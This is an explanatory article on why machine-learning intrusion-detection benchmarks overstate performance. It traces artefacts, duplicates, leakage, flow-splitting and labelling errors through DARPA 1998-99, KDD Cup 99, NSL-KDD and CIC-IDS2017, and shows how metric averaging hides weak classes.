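# Dataset artefacts and the validity of benchmarks for machine-learning intrusion detection

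## How intrusion detectors are trained and scored

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises alerts on suspected attacks. Traditional systems, such as Snort and Suricata, compare traffic with signatures, which are hand-written descriptions of known attacks. These systems miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Researchers have tried to detect such attacks with machine learning. They collect many examples of harmless and hostile traffic, and an algorithm fits a rule that separates the two.

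Researchers usually test such a rule on a public dataset of recorded traffic, and the results are very often close to perfect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists many studies with scores of 98% or more. Campos then repeated the usual procedure on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used recording of traffic on a staged office network. With default settings, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) separated attacks from normal traffic with an F1 score (defined below, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.997 to 0.999. Newer systems score similarly, and *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores between 98.79% and 99.89% on six public datasets.

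Intrusions remain frequent, and victims often notice them only after weeks or months. Campos points out that such benchmark results, taken at face value, would mean that intrusion detection is essentially solved. The way the datasets are made partly explains this discrepancy.

### Why the traffic is staged

Most public datasets come from a testbed, a controlled network in which researchers stage both the normal activity and the attacks. Flood, Engelen and colleagues give two reasons for this in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*. Publishing real traffic exposes private information, and it is very hard to establish which real traffic is malicious.

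Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) discuss anonymisation and labelling in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets. Removing addresses and message contents protects users, but it also makes the data useless for any detector that inspects contents. Network traffic is harder to label than everyday photographs, because even specialists struggle to tell whether a given connection was hostile, and detection tools contradict one another. Knowing that a machine is infected is not enough to label its connections, because it still sends ordinary traffic as well.

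A testbed puts no real user's mail at risk, and the researchers know which machine attacked and when because they launched the attack themselves. But testbed data is less realistic. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite work by Catillo and colleagues which found that many denial-of-service attacks (attempts to make a service unavailable) in public datasets were ineffective or relied on unrealistic server settings.

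### One attack, from testbed to score

Suppose a research group wants to record password guessing. On its testbed, most machines run scripts that imitate office work, and one runs a tool that tries password after password on a server's remote-login service. For each guess, the attacking machine and the server exchange a couple of dozen packets, small units of data whose headers carry addresses and delivery information. This setup can already introduce an artefact, a pattern that comes from how the data was produced and not from the attack itself, because a tool with fixed settings makes every attack look nearly the same. Flood and colleagues found datasets in which the attackers requested the same web page throughout, or attacked closed ports, where no service was listening.

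Recording software then writes the raw packets to a packet capture (PCAP) file. If the group records normal traffic on one day and attacks on another, the timestamps alone are enough to tell the two apart. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines a recording of connected devices that has this problem.

For most detectors, a tool first condenses packets into flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for flow data, defines a flow as the packets that pass a measuring point during some time interval and share certain properties. These properties are traditionally the "5-tuple": source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. A port is a number that identifies a service or program on a machine. In the datasets, each flow is one row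 of a table, with perhaps 80 columns for features such as duration, packet counts, packet sizes and gaps between packets.

This step discards much of the information in the traffic. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, explain that practitioners accept the loss because encryption hides the contents anyway, privacy rules restrict reading them, and busy networks carry too much traffic for full inspection. The main source of artefacts at this step is a fault in the tool, which may split one connection into several flows or compute a column wrongly.

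Next, the group labels the rows. There are millions, too many to label by hand, so the group writes a rule such as "every flow between the attacking machine and the server from 14:00 to 15:00 is an attack". This rule mislabels any harmless or failed connection between the two machines during that hour as an attack, and any attack traffic outside that hour as benign.

The group now divides the rows into a training set, which the algorithm uses to fit its rule, and a test set. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that many datasets come without an official division, so every study makes its own. The common choice is a random split, which assigns individual flows by chance, often 70% to training and 30% to testing. This can cause leakage, where information from the test data passes into training. A password-guessing run yields thousands of almost identical flows, and a random split puts some of them on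 each side, so the test set consists largely of near-copies of rows the algorithm has already processed. A grouped split avoids this by keeping all flows of one attack, day or capture on the same side. Rescaling the columns with statistics from the whole dataset, including the test rows, is a less obvious form of leakage, and El Mahdaouy and colleagues mention studies that do this.

Training mostly means running standard software. A supervised classifier fits a rule to the labelled rows, while an anomaly detector receives only benign rows and treats departures from them as suspect. Many detectors give each flow a score, and the researcher picks the threshold above which the detector raises an alert. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), for example, sets the threshold so that about 1% of benign flows cause an alert. The algorithm can use any artefact that survived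 the earlier steps just as it uses any other useful column.

Researchers finally score the detector on a test set, whose make-up can inflate the score. Fu and colleagues test with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, a ratio far from that of any ordinary network.

### Reading the scores

Take an invented test set of 1,000 flows. Of these, 900 are benign, 80 belong to a flood (an attack that buries a server in requests) and 20 to an attack on a web form. A confusion matrix sets the true classes against the predicted ones:

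| True class | Predicted benign | Predicted flood | Predicted web attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (900) | 890 | 10 | 0 |
| Flood (80) | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Web attack (20) | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Count every prediction of either attack as an alert. The detector raises 94 alerts, of which 84 are real attacks, so its precision is 84/94, or 89.4%. It catches 84 of the 100 attacks, a recall of 84%. Ten of the 900 harmless flows set off an alert, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

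F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.866

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot make up for poor recall with excellent precision. Accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, is 97.4% here, but a program that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 90%. Precision also has a weakness, since it falls when attacks are rarer than in the test set, even if recall and the false-positive rate don't change.

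With more than two classes, each class has its own F1. In the example, these are 0.986 for benign traffic, 0.941 for the flood and 0.333 for the web attack. The macro average, which counts every class equally, is 0.753. The weighted average, which counts each class in proportion to its size, is 0.969. Both averages come from the same predictions, in which the detector missed 16 of 20 web attacks. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) treats weighted F1 as close to accuracy and questions why it would be preferred to accuracy, since it is harder to interpret.

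"Macro F1" is itself ambiguous because two formulas share the name, as Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 0.828 instead of 0.753 in the example. The two versions of macro F1 can differ by as much as 0.5.

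The choice of average strongly affects scores on real data. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) compared nine models on CIC-IDS2017 under a random split, the setting in which near-perfect scores are routine. The best macro F1 was 0.776. Several of the weaker models still had high accuracy, and no model could usefully detect the rare class "Infiltration" (the best F1 was 0.04). Campos's random forest scored 0.998 on the same dataset when it had to name the type of attack. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but averaging probably explains a good part of the gap. A low macro average shows that the model does badly on some class, but a reader still needs the results for each class to find out which one, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises.

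### Shortcuts

None of these metrics depends on how the detector reached its answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change. In its example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it drops to random guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned their positions instead of the shapes.

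The same thing can happen with five invented flows from the password-guessing testbed. The time-to-live column shows a counter from the packet header. The sender's operating system sets its starting value, commonly 128 on Windows and 64 on Linux, and it drops by one at each router.

| Flow | Source address | Time-to-live | Service | Packets | Duration | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0.0.12 | 128 | web | 46 | 9 s | benign |
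| 2 | 10.0.0.15 | 128 | remote login | 810 | 21 min | benign |
| 3 | 10.0.0.99 | 64 | remote login | 24 | 2 s | attack |
| 4 | 10.0.0.99 | 64 | remote login | 25 | 2 s | attack |
| 5 | 10.0.0.99 | 64 | remote login | 24 | 2 s | attack |

The rule "the source is 10.0.0.99" classifies all five flows correctly, and so does "the login connection lasted only a few seconds". Only the second rule has anything to do with guessing passwords, but nothing in the table favors it over the first. Randomly splitting a longer recording into training and test sets would not help, because the attacks in the test set would also come from 10.0.0.99.

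If the attacker takes over the office computer 10.0.0.15 and guesses passwords from there, the address rule misses every attempt. The duration rule still works, though it would also raise an alert on an employee who mistypes a password and gives up. Deleting the address column is a common precaution, but it does not remove the problem, because the rule "the time-to-live is 64" also fits all five rows. That rule would miss the attacks from the Windows machine and raise an alert on any administrator who logs in from a Linux laptop.

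Real recordings can be almost as extreme as this example. In the recording of connected devices mentioned above, 99.5% of attack flows came from a single machine, excluding attacks that intercept other machines' traffic.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that no score can show whether a model learned the shortcut or the intended rule if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses data produced under different conditions, can show this. They cite a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Finding shortcuts by inspection is harder, because one has to know the field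 to see that a token, or a time-to-live, should not matter. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends explanation techniques, which trace a prediction back to the columns that produced it.

### What a score can support

A benchmark's validity depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) takes this view from psychological testing, where an intelligence test may be a sound basis for one decision and a poor one for another. A score supports a conclusion when combined with certain assumptions, and more ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. For intrusion detection, it helps to distinguish three conclusions.

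The claim that one model beats another on a given dataset needs a test set that is large enough, independent of the training data and drawn from the same source. Leakage breaks that independence. When these conditions hold, the ranking of models can be more reliable than their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, where models did 11% to 14% worse on a re-created test set but kept their order. However, scores don't give a useful ranking when every model is at or near the maximum. Zaro's four detectors caught between 99.9% and 100% of known attacks under a random split, which Zaro calls "a ceiling, not an estimate of field performance".

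To support the claim that a model recognises a particular kind of attack, the recorded examples must represent that attack as it occurs elsewhere, with other tools, targets and networks, and the score must hold up on other data. If the model relies on a shortcut, this claim fails, even though the ranking on the original dataset is unaffected. The broader claim that a detector recognises attacks in general needs even stronger evidence. When Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from training and tested on that family, average detection fell to 76% for the best of the four detectors and 23% for the worst.

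Whether a model will help in a live network depends on how many false alerts the staff can check, how rare attacks are, how much harm a missed attack does, and how fast the traffic changes. Fu and colleagues conclude that their system is practical for real-world deployment. They have some evidence beyond the test score: when they ran the system's rules inside Suricata on replayed test traffic, F1 stayed above 97.5%. But the replayed traffic has any artefacts that were in the recordings, and they leave a trial on large-scale production traffic to future work.

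## The first benchmarks: DARPA 1998–1999 and KDD Cup 99

Doubts about whether results on staged traffic carry over to real networks are almost as old as the public datasets. The first large datasets came from two evaluations of intrusion detectors that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. Researchers then condensed the 1998 recording into a table for KDD Cup 99, a data-mining contest. That table was the usual test for machine-learning detectors for at least the next ten years.

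### A common test for rival systems

Before 1998, developers mostly tested one system at a time, with a few attacks and little background traffic. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), Lippmann, Fried and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier evaluation that had compared many systems on shared data and measured both detections and false alarms. They modelled their evaluation on DARPA's yearly speech recognition tests, which used common recordings and had helped research advance. Its main purpose was to expose weaknesses so that developers could work on them.

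The team first considered recording a working network under attack, but this raised privacy problems and the attacks could have damaged the network. They then considered cleaning a real recording and inserting attacks into it, but it was too hard to remove all private information or to insert attacks without creating artefacts. They instead built an isolated testbed that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Scripts simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. Modified system software made a few computers look like thousands. Some emails contained artificial text with the same word-pair frequencies as about 10,000 real messages.

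The team launched more than 300 attacks of four kinds on this network: denial-of-service attacks; probes, which scan a network for weak points; remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine; and user-to-root attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account gains an administrator's powers. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of recordings with the attacks labelled, then searched for attacks in two further weeks of recordings without labels.

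At ten false alarms a day, the best systems found 63% to 93% of the attacks that had also occurred in training. These results are modest next to the 99% reported in many later studies. The systems also missed roughly half of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks, so the 1999 evaluation concentrated on new attacks. It added a Windows NT machine as a target and, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two attack-free weeks of training data for anomaly detectors.

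### What the evaluators had not shown

In the best-known critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University called the evaluation a "significant and monumental undertaking" and then described what its published record left out.

The evaluators claimed that their background traffic resembled that of real Air Force bases. As far as McHugh could tell, their evidence concerned the wording of emails and how often users ran various Unix programs. But a false-alarm rate depends on how often harmless traffic looks suspicious, and nobody had shown that a detector would raise about as many false alarms on the artificial traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of debris, such as malformed packets from faulty software and spontaneous packet storms that look just like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the evaluators had considered including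 it. The traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four training days McHugh checked, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500.

The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Probes were by far the most common kind of attack in practice, but the 1998 data contained only 64 of them, compared with 114 user-to-root, 99 denial-of-service and 34 remote-to-local attacks. An overall detection rate on that mix is a poor guide to performance at any real site. Nearly all the attacks other than probes also went to a few machines, so a participant could easily have cut false alarms by watching only those, though McHugh accused nobody of doing this.

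McHugh also raised more technical objections to the scoring. The evaluators plotted the share of attacks detected against the number of false alarms per day. That number depends on how busy the network is as well as on the detector, so editing the timestamps would change it. McHugh estimated that it might be ten to a hundred times higher on a network carrying megabits per second. Percentages avoid this problem, but they need a denominator. DARPA's goal was a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and McHugh asked "0.1% of what". A detector that judges every packet makes far more decisions than one that judges whole connections, so the same percentage would produce many more false alarms.

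The evaluators conceded part of this. In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) wrote that their simple network was not representative of an Air Force base and that false-alarm rates measured on it might not hold at any real location. They also reported a check of the kind McHugh had asked for. They had designed details of the traffic, such as word frequencies, to give false-alarm rates similar to those of ASIM, a detector the Air Force was already using. However, the details they list concern the text of emails, login sessions and file transfers, so matching them does not help a detector that examines packet headers.

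McHugh had shown that the evaluators never demonstrated that their data were realistic, but had not shown that a lack of realism changed the results. McHugh's answer to whether it mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not". McHugh also accepted that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, since that finding hardly depends on the background traffic.

### A detector that reads one byte

Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan of the Florida Institute of Technology supplied the missing evidence. They had built several anomaly detectors and noticed that some of the detections on the 1999 data made no sense. One detector caught many attacks because the time-to-live counter in the hostile packets was lower by one than in the background traffic. Most background packets had values of 127 or 254, and some attacks had 126 or 253. The likely cause was that the evaluators had generated attacks and background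 traffic on different physical machines, even where both carried the same source address. Nothing about the attacks required those values. (The same counter gives attacks away in some later datasets too.)

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) tested a detector that "could not possibly work" to find out how much such accidents could improve its results. The detector looks at a single byte in each packet that opens a connection to the base. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur. During testing it raises an alarm at any value that has not appeared before, unless another such value appeared in the preceding minute. They used the first two weeks of data to choose promising bytes, the third to train the detector, and the last two to test it. The traffic they used from the last two weeks contained traces of 177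 attacks.

The best version, which read the third byte of the source address, detected 79 of the 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with up to 100 false alarms. A version that read only the time-to-live detected 24 attacks with 4 false alarms. Florida Tech still hosts the source code, so anyone with the recordings can repeat the test.

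Mahoney and Chan then compared the attack-free weeks with traffic from their own department's main server. They counted how many different values each field took:

| Field in incoming traffic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Source addresses of remote clients | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live | 9 | 177 |
| Window size (how much data the sender can accept) | 7 | 523 |
| Browser or other web client | 5 | 807 |
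| Version of the secure-login client | 1 | 32 |

The real sample's larger size accounts for some of the difference, but the counts also grew differently. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the simulated traffic, while 53% of the real addresses appeared only in the second half of the real traffic. An anomaly detector that has learned the 29 addresses will flag any new one. On the testbed it will often be right, but on a public web server it would also flag the new visitors who arrive all day.

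Some attacks stood out for equally accidental reasons. Two attacks on the mail server were the only mail connections in the simulation that skipped the customary greeting. About 3% of real mail connections also skip the greeting, and an attacker could easily include it.

### Adding real traffic

Mahoney and Chan wanted to keep using the recordings. They thought that Lincoln Laboratory had simulated most of the attacks correctly and that only the background traffic was flawed, so they added real traffic from a university server. They mixed in one hour of it for every hour of simulation and shifted its timestamps so that the server appeared to belong to the simulated base.

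They left the simulated background in, for a simple reason. Suppose a field takes r_S different values in the simulation and r_R in the real traffic. The number of values in the mixture, r_M, then satisfies

max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R

With the address counts in the table, the mixture would have between 24,924 and 24,953 different addresses, almost the same as the real traffic alone. The argument fails for any field where the real traffic adds few or no values. The university server had no traffic from telnet, an old form of remote login, and as a single machine it added only one destination address. Mahoney and Chan had to adapt some of the detectors to prevent them from using such fields to tell the two sources apart.

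The one-byte detector did far worse on the mixed data. The version that had found 79 attacks found none. The time-to-live version found 5, and its false alarms rose from 4 to 43. The version that read the first byte of the source address still found 4 attacks, all of them floods with forged addresses from an unused range, which is a sensible reason to raise an alarm.

They also tested five serious detectors: SPADE (an add-on for Snort) and four of their own. For each detection, they asked whether the attack could plausibly have caused the anomaly. For example, an unfamiliar source address counted as legitimate evidence of password guessing, but not of an attack on a public web server. They admit that these criteria are somewhat subjective. The table gives legitimate detections out of all detections, at 100 false alarms (200 for SPADE).

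| Detector | Simulated traffic | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| PHAD | 31 of 51 | 19 of 23 |
| ALAD | 16 of 47 | 10 of 12 |
| LERAD | 49 of 87 | 25 of 30 |
| NETAD | 61 of 128 | 27 of 41 |

When real traffic was mixed in, the share of detections that were legitimate rose for every detector, but the number of legitimate detections fell. LERAD, which learns rules about connections, lost 57 detections, 33 of them questionable and 24 legitimate. It also had to discard about half of its rules because they raised false alarms during training, compared with 10% to 20% before. Artefacts had therefore inflated the scores both by making some attacks detectable that should not have been and because the regular background traffic kept false alarms low, which let the detectors run at a more sensitive setting.

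Still, 25 legitimate detections survived, so LERAD had learned something about attacks. The exact number is uncertain because the real traffic came from one server and contained attacks of its own, including 33 suspicious web requests, which may have hidden some of the simulated attacks. All five of LERAD's remaining questionable detections relied on the destination address, which the method could not test. The artefacts themselves are well established. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) found many of them again with a different tool, along with extreme variation in the traffic over time.

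### From recordings to a table

Most machine-learning researchers used KDD Cup 99 rather than the DARPA packets themselves. Each row in KDD Cup 99 summarises one connection from the 1998 recording. The UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning* describes how Salvatore Stolfo and colleagues designed features to help separate attacks from normal connections. Some are simple, like the duration and the number of bytes sent. Others count the failed logins in a connection, or the connections to the same machine in the past two seconds. The dataset has 41 features and about 4.9 million training rows. The test file includes 14 attack types absent from the training data.

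The table has no columns for time-to-live, source address or window size. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), conclude that the artefacts Mahoney and Chan found do not affect it. That seems mostly right, but the column that counts faulty packet fragments may be an exception. Mahoney and Chan found no fragments in the simulated background traffic of 1999. If the 1998 background traffic also had none, any value above zero in that column would indicate an attack.

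Leaving out addresses and times has a less welcome effect, because many records of the same flood can become identical rows. In one day of the 1998 training data, a flood of about 15 minutes accounted for most of 527,848 packets of a single type. According to earlier work that Tavallaee and colleagues cite, two kinds of flood make up over 71% of the KDD Cup 99 test data, so floods are probably the source of most of the copies. Tavallaee and colleagues counted how many rows were left once they had removed the copies:

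| Part of KDD Cup 99 | Rows | Distinct rows | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.3% |
| Training, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.4% |
| Test, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.3% |
| Test, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.9% |

78% of the training rows and 75% of the test rows are redundant. Attacks make up 80% of the training rows but only 24% of the distinct ones.

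### How copies reward memorising

In an invented table of 100 rows, 81 are copies of a single flood row, 9 are other attacks, and 10 are harmless connections. No two of those last 19 rows are the same. The "detector" is a list of every training row with its label. It looks up each test row and returns the stored label, or "harmless" if it finds no match.

A random split puts 70 rows in the training set and 30 in the test set. The test set typically contains 24 flood rows, 3 other attacks and 3 harmless connections. The list contains the flood row, so it labels all 24 copies correctly. It also labels the 3 harmless connections correctly by default, but misses the other 3 attacks. Its accuracy is 27/30 (90%) and its recall is 24/27 (89%), with no false alarms.

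Deleting the copies leaves 20 rows, 10 of them attacks. A test set of 6 might then contain 3 attacks and 3 harmless connections. The list could only ever recognise attacks it had stored, and none of these is stored, so it labels all 6 harmless. Accuracy drops to 50% and recall to zero.

Tavallaee and colleagues found that studies of KDD Cup 99 commonly used one of two procedures. Some drew both the training and the test rows from the training file, while others took the test rows from the separate test file. The second procedure is a better test, but copies distort its results too, because one frequent row can decide the score. Copies can even lower the score. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, scored only 65% on the test file, largely because it mislabelled one of the most frequent rows. It was the only one of seven methods whose score rose on the repaired data.

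### NSL-KDD and what it left alone

Tavallaee and colleagues next measured how easy the remaining problem was. They trained seven common methods, including decision trees, a neural network and naive Bayes (a simple probability model), with default settings. They trained each method on three random samples of 50,000 rows, each about 1% of the training file, which gave 21 classifiers. All 21 gave the correct label for 98% of the rows in the training file and 87% of those in the test file, which left little room for a new method to show an improvement.

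Duplicates explain only part of this. All 21 classifiers were still correct on 93.8% of the distinct training rows and 83.4% of the distinct test rows, so removing the duplicates would have left the benchmark nearly as easy.

The authors therefore also selected rows by difficulty when they made NSL-KDD, their repaired version. They sorted the distinct rows into five groups by how many of the 21 classifiers had labelled them correctly, and kept a smaller share of the larger groups. They kept all 407 rows that at most five classifiers got right, which made up 0.04% of the training data, but only about 6% of the rows that every classifier got right, which made up 93.8%. NSL-KDD has 125,973 training rows and 22,544 test rows, few enough for researchers to use all of them instead of each drawing a different sample. A harder test set of 11,850 rows leaves out the rows that all 21 classifiers labelled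 correctly.

This makes NSL-KDD better for comparing methods, but a method's score on it is hard to interpret in any other way. The proportions of its records depend on how often seven methods misclassified them in 2009, not on how often such traffic occurs on a network. The last column of the file is the difficulty score, according to the dataset catalogue of Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute. Users have to delete this column before training, because it was calculated using the true labels.

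Selecting rows could not fix the flaws in the original recording. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledge that NSL-KDD still has some of the problems McHugh described and may not represent real networks. Its background traffic is still simulated, its attacks date from 1998, and it still contains near-duplicate records that differ in only one column. They released it because there were so few public alternatives.

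Alternatives have since appeared, and *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) compared several, but the old tables are still easy to get. The University of New Brunswick, which published NSL-KDD, lets anyone redistribute it, and unofficial copies circulate. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, includes KDD Cup 99 in its catalogue of ready-made datasets. The description there repeats the contest's phrase "a standard set of data to be audited" and doesn't warn about duplicates. A newcomer can therefore load the table without coming across any of the critiques, although the catalogue entry is not evidence of how many studies from 2025 and 2026 rely on it.

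## Errors in flows and labels: CIC-IDS2017

The University of New Brunswick, which published NSL-KDD, also made CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used newer datasets. Its Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded the traffic over five days in July 2017. Several groups have since found errors in the dataset, mostly from after the recording, when software condensed the packets into flows and the institute labelled the flows. Because the institute had published the packets as well as the finished table, these groups could redo the faulty steps and measure how much each error had raised or lowered the scores.

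### Five days on a staged office network

Researchers at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity had reviewed eleven datasets released since 1998 and judged most of them outdated and unreliable. They drew up eleven criteria for a good benchmark, such as complete traffic capture, diverse attacks and full labels. According to the dataset's home page, *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, no earlier dataset met all eleven criteria. Their top priority was realistic background traffic, which they generated with software that imitated the habits of 25 users who browsed the web, sent email, transferred files and logged in to remote machines.

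Monday's traffic is all harmless. On Tuesday the attackers guessed passwords. On Wednesday they tried to overload a web server with four different tools and ran Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory. On Thursday morning they attacked a website by guessing passwords, cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and SQL injection (entering database commands in a form). That afternoon they infected machines inside the network, which is labelled "infiltration" in the dataset. Friday's attacks were a botnet (infected machines controlled remotely), port scans, which search a machine for open services, and a flood of traffic from three machines at once.

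The institute's tool, CICFlowMeter, turned about 50 gigabytes of packets into 2,830,743 flows with more than 80 columns. Each flow is classed as benign or as one of 14 attacks.

Many researchers then used the table and took their high scores as confirmation that it was sound. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) checked it by reading CICFlowMeter's source code, inspecting flows by hand and rebuilding the table from the packets.

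### One connection, several flows

All the attacks use TCP, a protocol in which two machines set up a connection before they exchange data. Flags in the packet headers control the connection. SYN opens it, ACK acknowledges what has arrived, and FIN means the sender has no more data to send. The connection ends normally once both sides have sent a FIN. A packet with the RST (reset) flag ends it immediately.

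CICFlowMeter closed a flow at the first FIN, when the other side still had packets to send. For a single invented password guess, the result looks like this:

| Packets, in order | Flow |
|---|---|
| The two machines open the connection | 1 |
| The attacker sends a password and the server rejects it | 1 |
| The server sends a FIN | 1, which ends here |
| The attacker acknowledges the FIN and sends its own | 2 |
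| The server acknowledges that FIN | 3 |

Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022) report in *Network Intrusion Detection* that the third flow stays open for up to 120 seconds. If the same two ports start a new connection in that time, the tool adds the new packets to that flow.

Engelen and colleagues call the leftover flows "TCP appendices". Most consist of two packets that carry no data, but they have the same label as the connection they came from. Appendices made up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of some attack classes. After the researchers rejoined them to their connections, the number of password-guessing flows against the file-transfer service fell from 7,934 to 3,984.

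The tool also did not end a flow at a reset, so it could merge two separate connections into one. An appendix that timed out sometimes caused the tool to swap the source and destination of the next flow. Because the labels depended on the direction of the flow, some attack flows were labelled benign.

### Labels from addresses and a clock

The institute labelled every flow from an attacker to a victim during an attack's time window as that attack. The windows on the home page were imprecise, so Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them to reproduce the labels.

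This rule does not check whether a flow contains an attack. Every attack in the dataset except port scans needs an established connection over which the attacker sends data, but many of the labelled flows contain none. The botnet's controller rejected two out of three connections from the infected machines. Two of the overload attacks seem to have brought the web server down, after which the attackers' further connections failed. Most of the flows labelled as web password guessing or cross-site scripting were also empty, because a few long flows contained nearly all the attempts.

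Engelen and colleagues relabelled these flows as "Attempted" and counted them as benign in their tests. They argue that a detector that judges each flow separately cannot know whether a failed connection belongs to a larger attack. Counting the flows as benign makes sense for such a detector, but a security team would still want to know about an office computer that keeps trying to contact a botnet controller.

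Their table puts 447,362 flows in the "Attempted" category, but the reductions in the individual attack classes add up to only 9,103. The larger number is probably a copying error, because it equals the number of benign flows that disappeared in the previous step.

One fault is in the recorded traffic, so a new flow tool cannot correct it. DoS Hulk is the largest attack class, with 41% of all attack flows in the original table. The tool is supposed to tie up a web server by making it hold each connection open for about two minutes, but the version on the testbed asked the server to close each connection, which made the attack ineffective.

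### The same classifier on three versions

To see how the errors affected scores, Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on three versions of the data. The first reproduced the original table, the second had repaired flows but kept the original labelling rule, and the third had both repaired flows and new labels for the failed connections. They used 75% of the flows for training and 25% for testing each time.

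| Class | Flows, original | Flows, final | F1, original | F1, flows repaired | F1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
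| Weighted average, all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Repairing the flows lowered the F1 score of four classes in the table. In these classes, the forest had been better at recognising appendices than ordinary attack flows, so the error had inflated their scores. Relabelling the failed connections raised scores, because under the old labels the forest had to classify empty connections as web attacks or botnet traffic and often failed.

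The size of the gains is hard to interpret, partly because the final version has so few scripting flows that only about seven can be in the test set, and only three test flows are SQL injections. The corrections also changed the labels in both the training and test sets. If the forest classifies a rejected botnet connection as benign, that counts as an error in the original data but as correct in the final data. Part of the rise from 0.60 to 0.99 may therefore come from an easier test rather than a better classifier.

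### Why the average did not move

The weighted average is 0.99 in all three versions, although the botnet score rose by 0.39 and the scripting score by 0.61. It multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share of the flows. There are 652 scripting flows among 2.83 million, a share of 0.00023. Compared with a perfect score for that class, an F1 of 0.18 therefore costs the average

0.00023 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.00019

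or about 0.0002, which disappears when the result is rounded to two decimal places. Even an F1 of zero would cost only 0.00023. The five small attack classes in the table and Heartbleed, which has 11 flows, together contain 4,183 flows, or 0.15% of the total. A detector that scored zero on all six would lose only about 0.0015.

The macro average, calculated from the published scores of all 15 classes, does change, from 0.81 for the original data to 0.79 after the flow repair and 0.90 for the final version. The institute's own evaluation reported only totals for the whole test set, so its readers could not have noticed that any class had low scores.

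### What the forest had learned

Engelen and colleagues also measured which columns the forest relied on. It separated appendices from ordinary flows mainly by the number of SYN flags and the average size of returning packets. This is plausible because an appendix starts after the connection has opened and carries no data. The forest then identified an appendix's class from the total length of the headers sent, the number of packets sent, the smallest segment size and the initial window size. They say these four values reflect the particular tools the attackers used and are unrelated to what the attacks do. Window size was also suspiciously uniform in the DARPA data.

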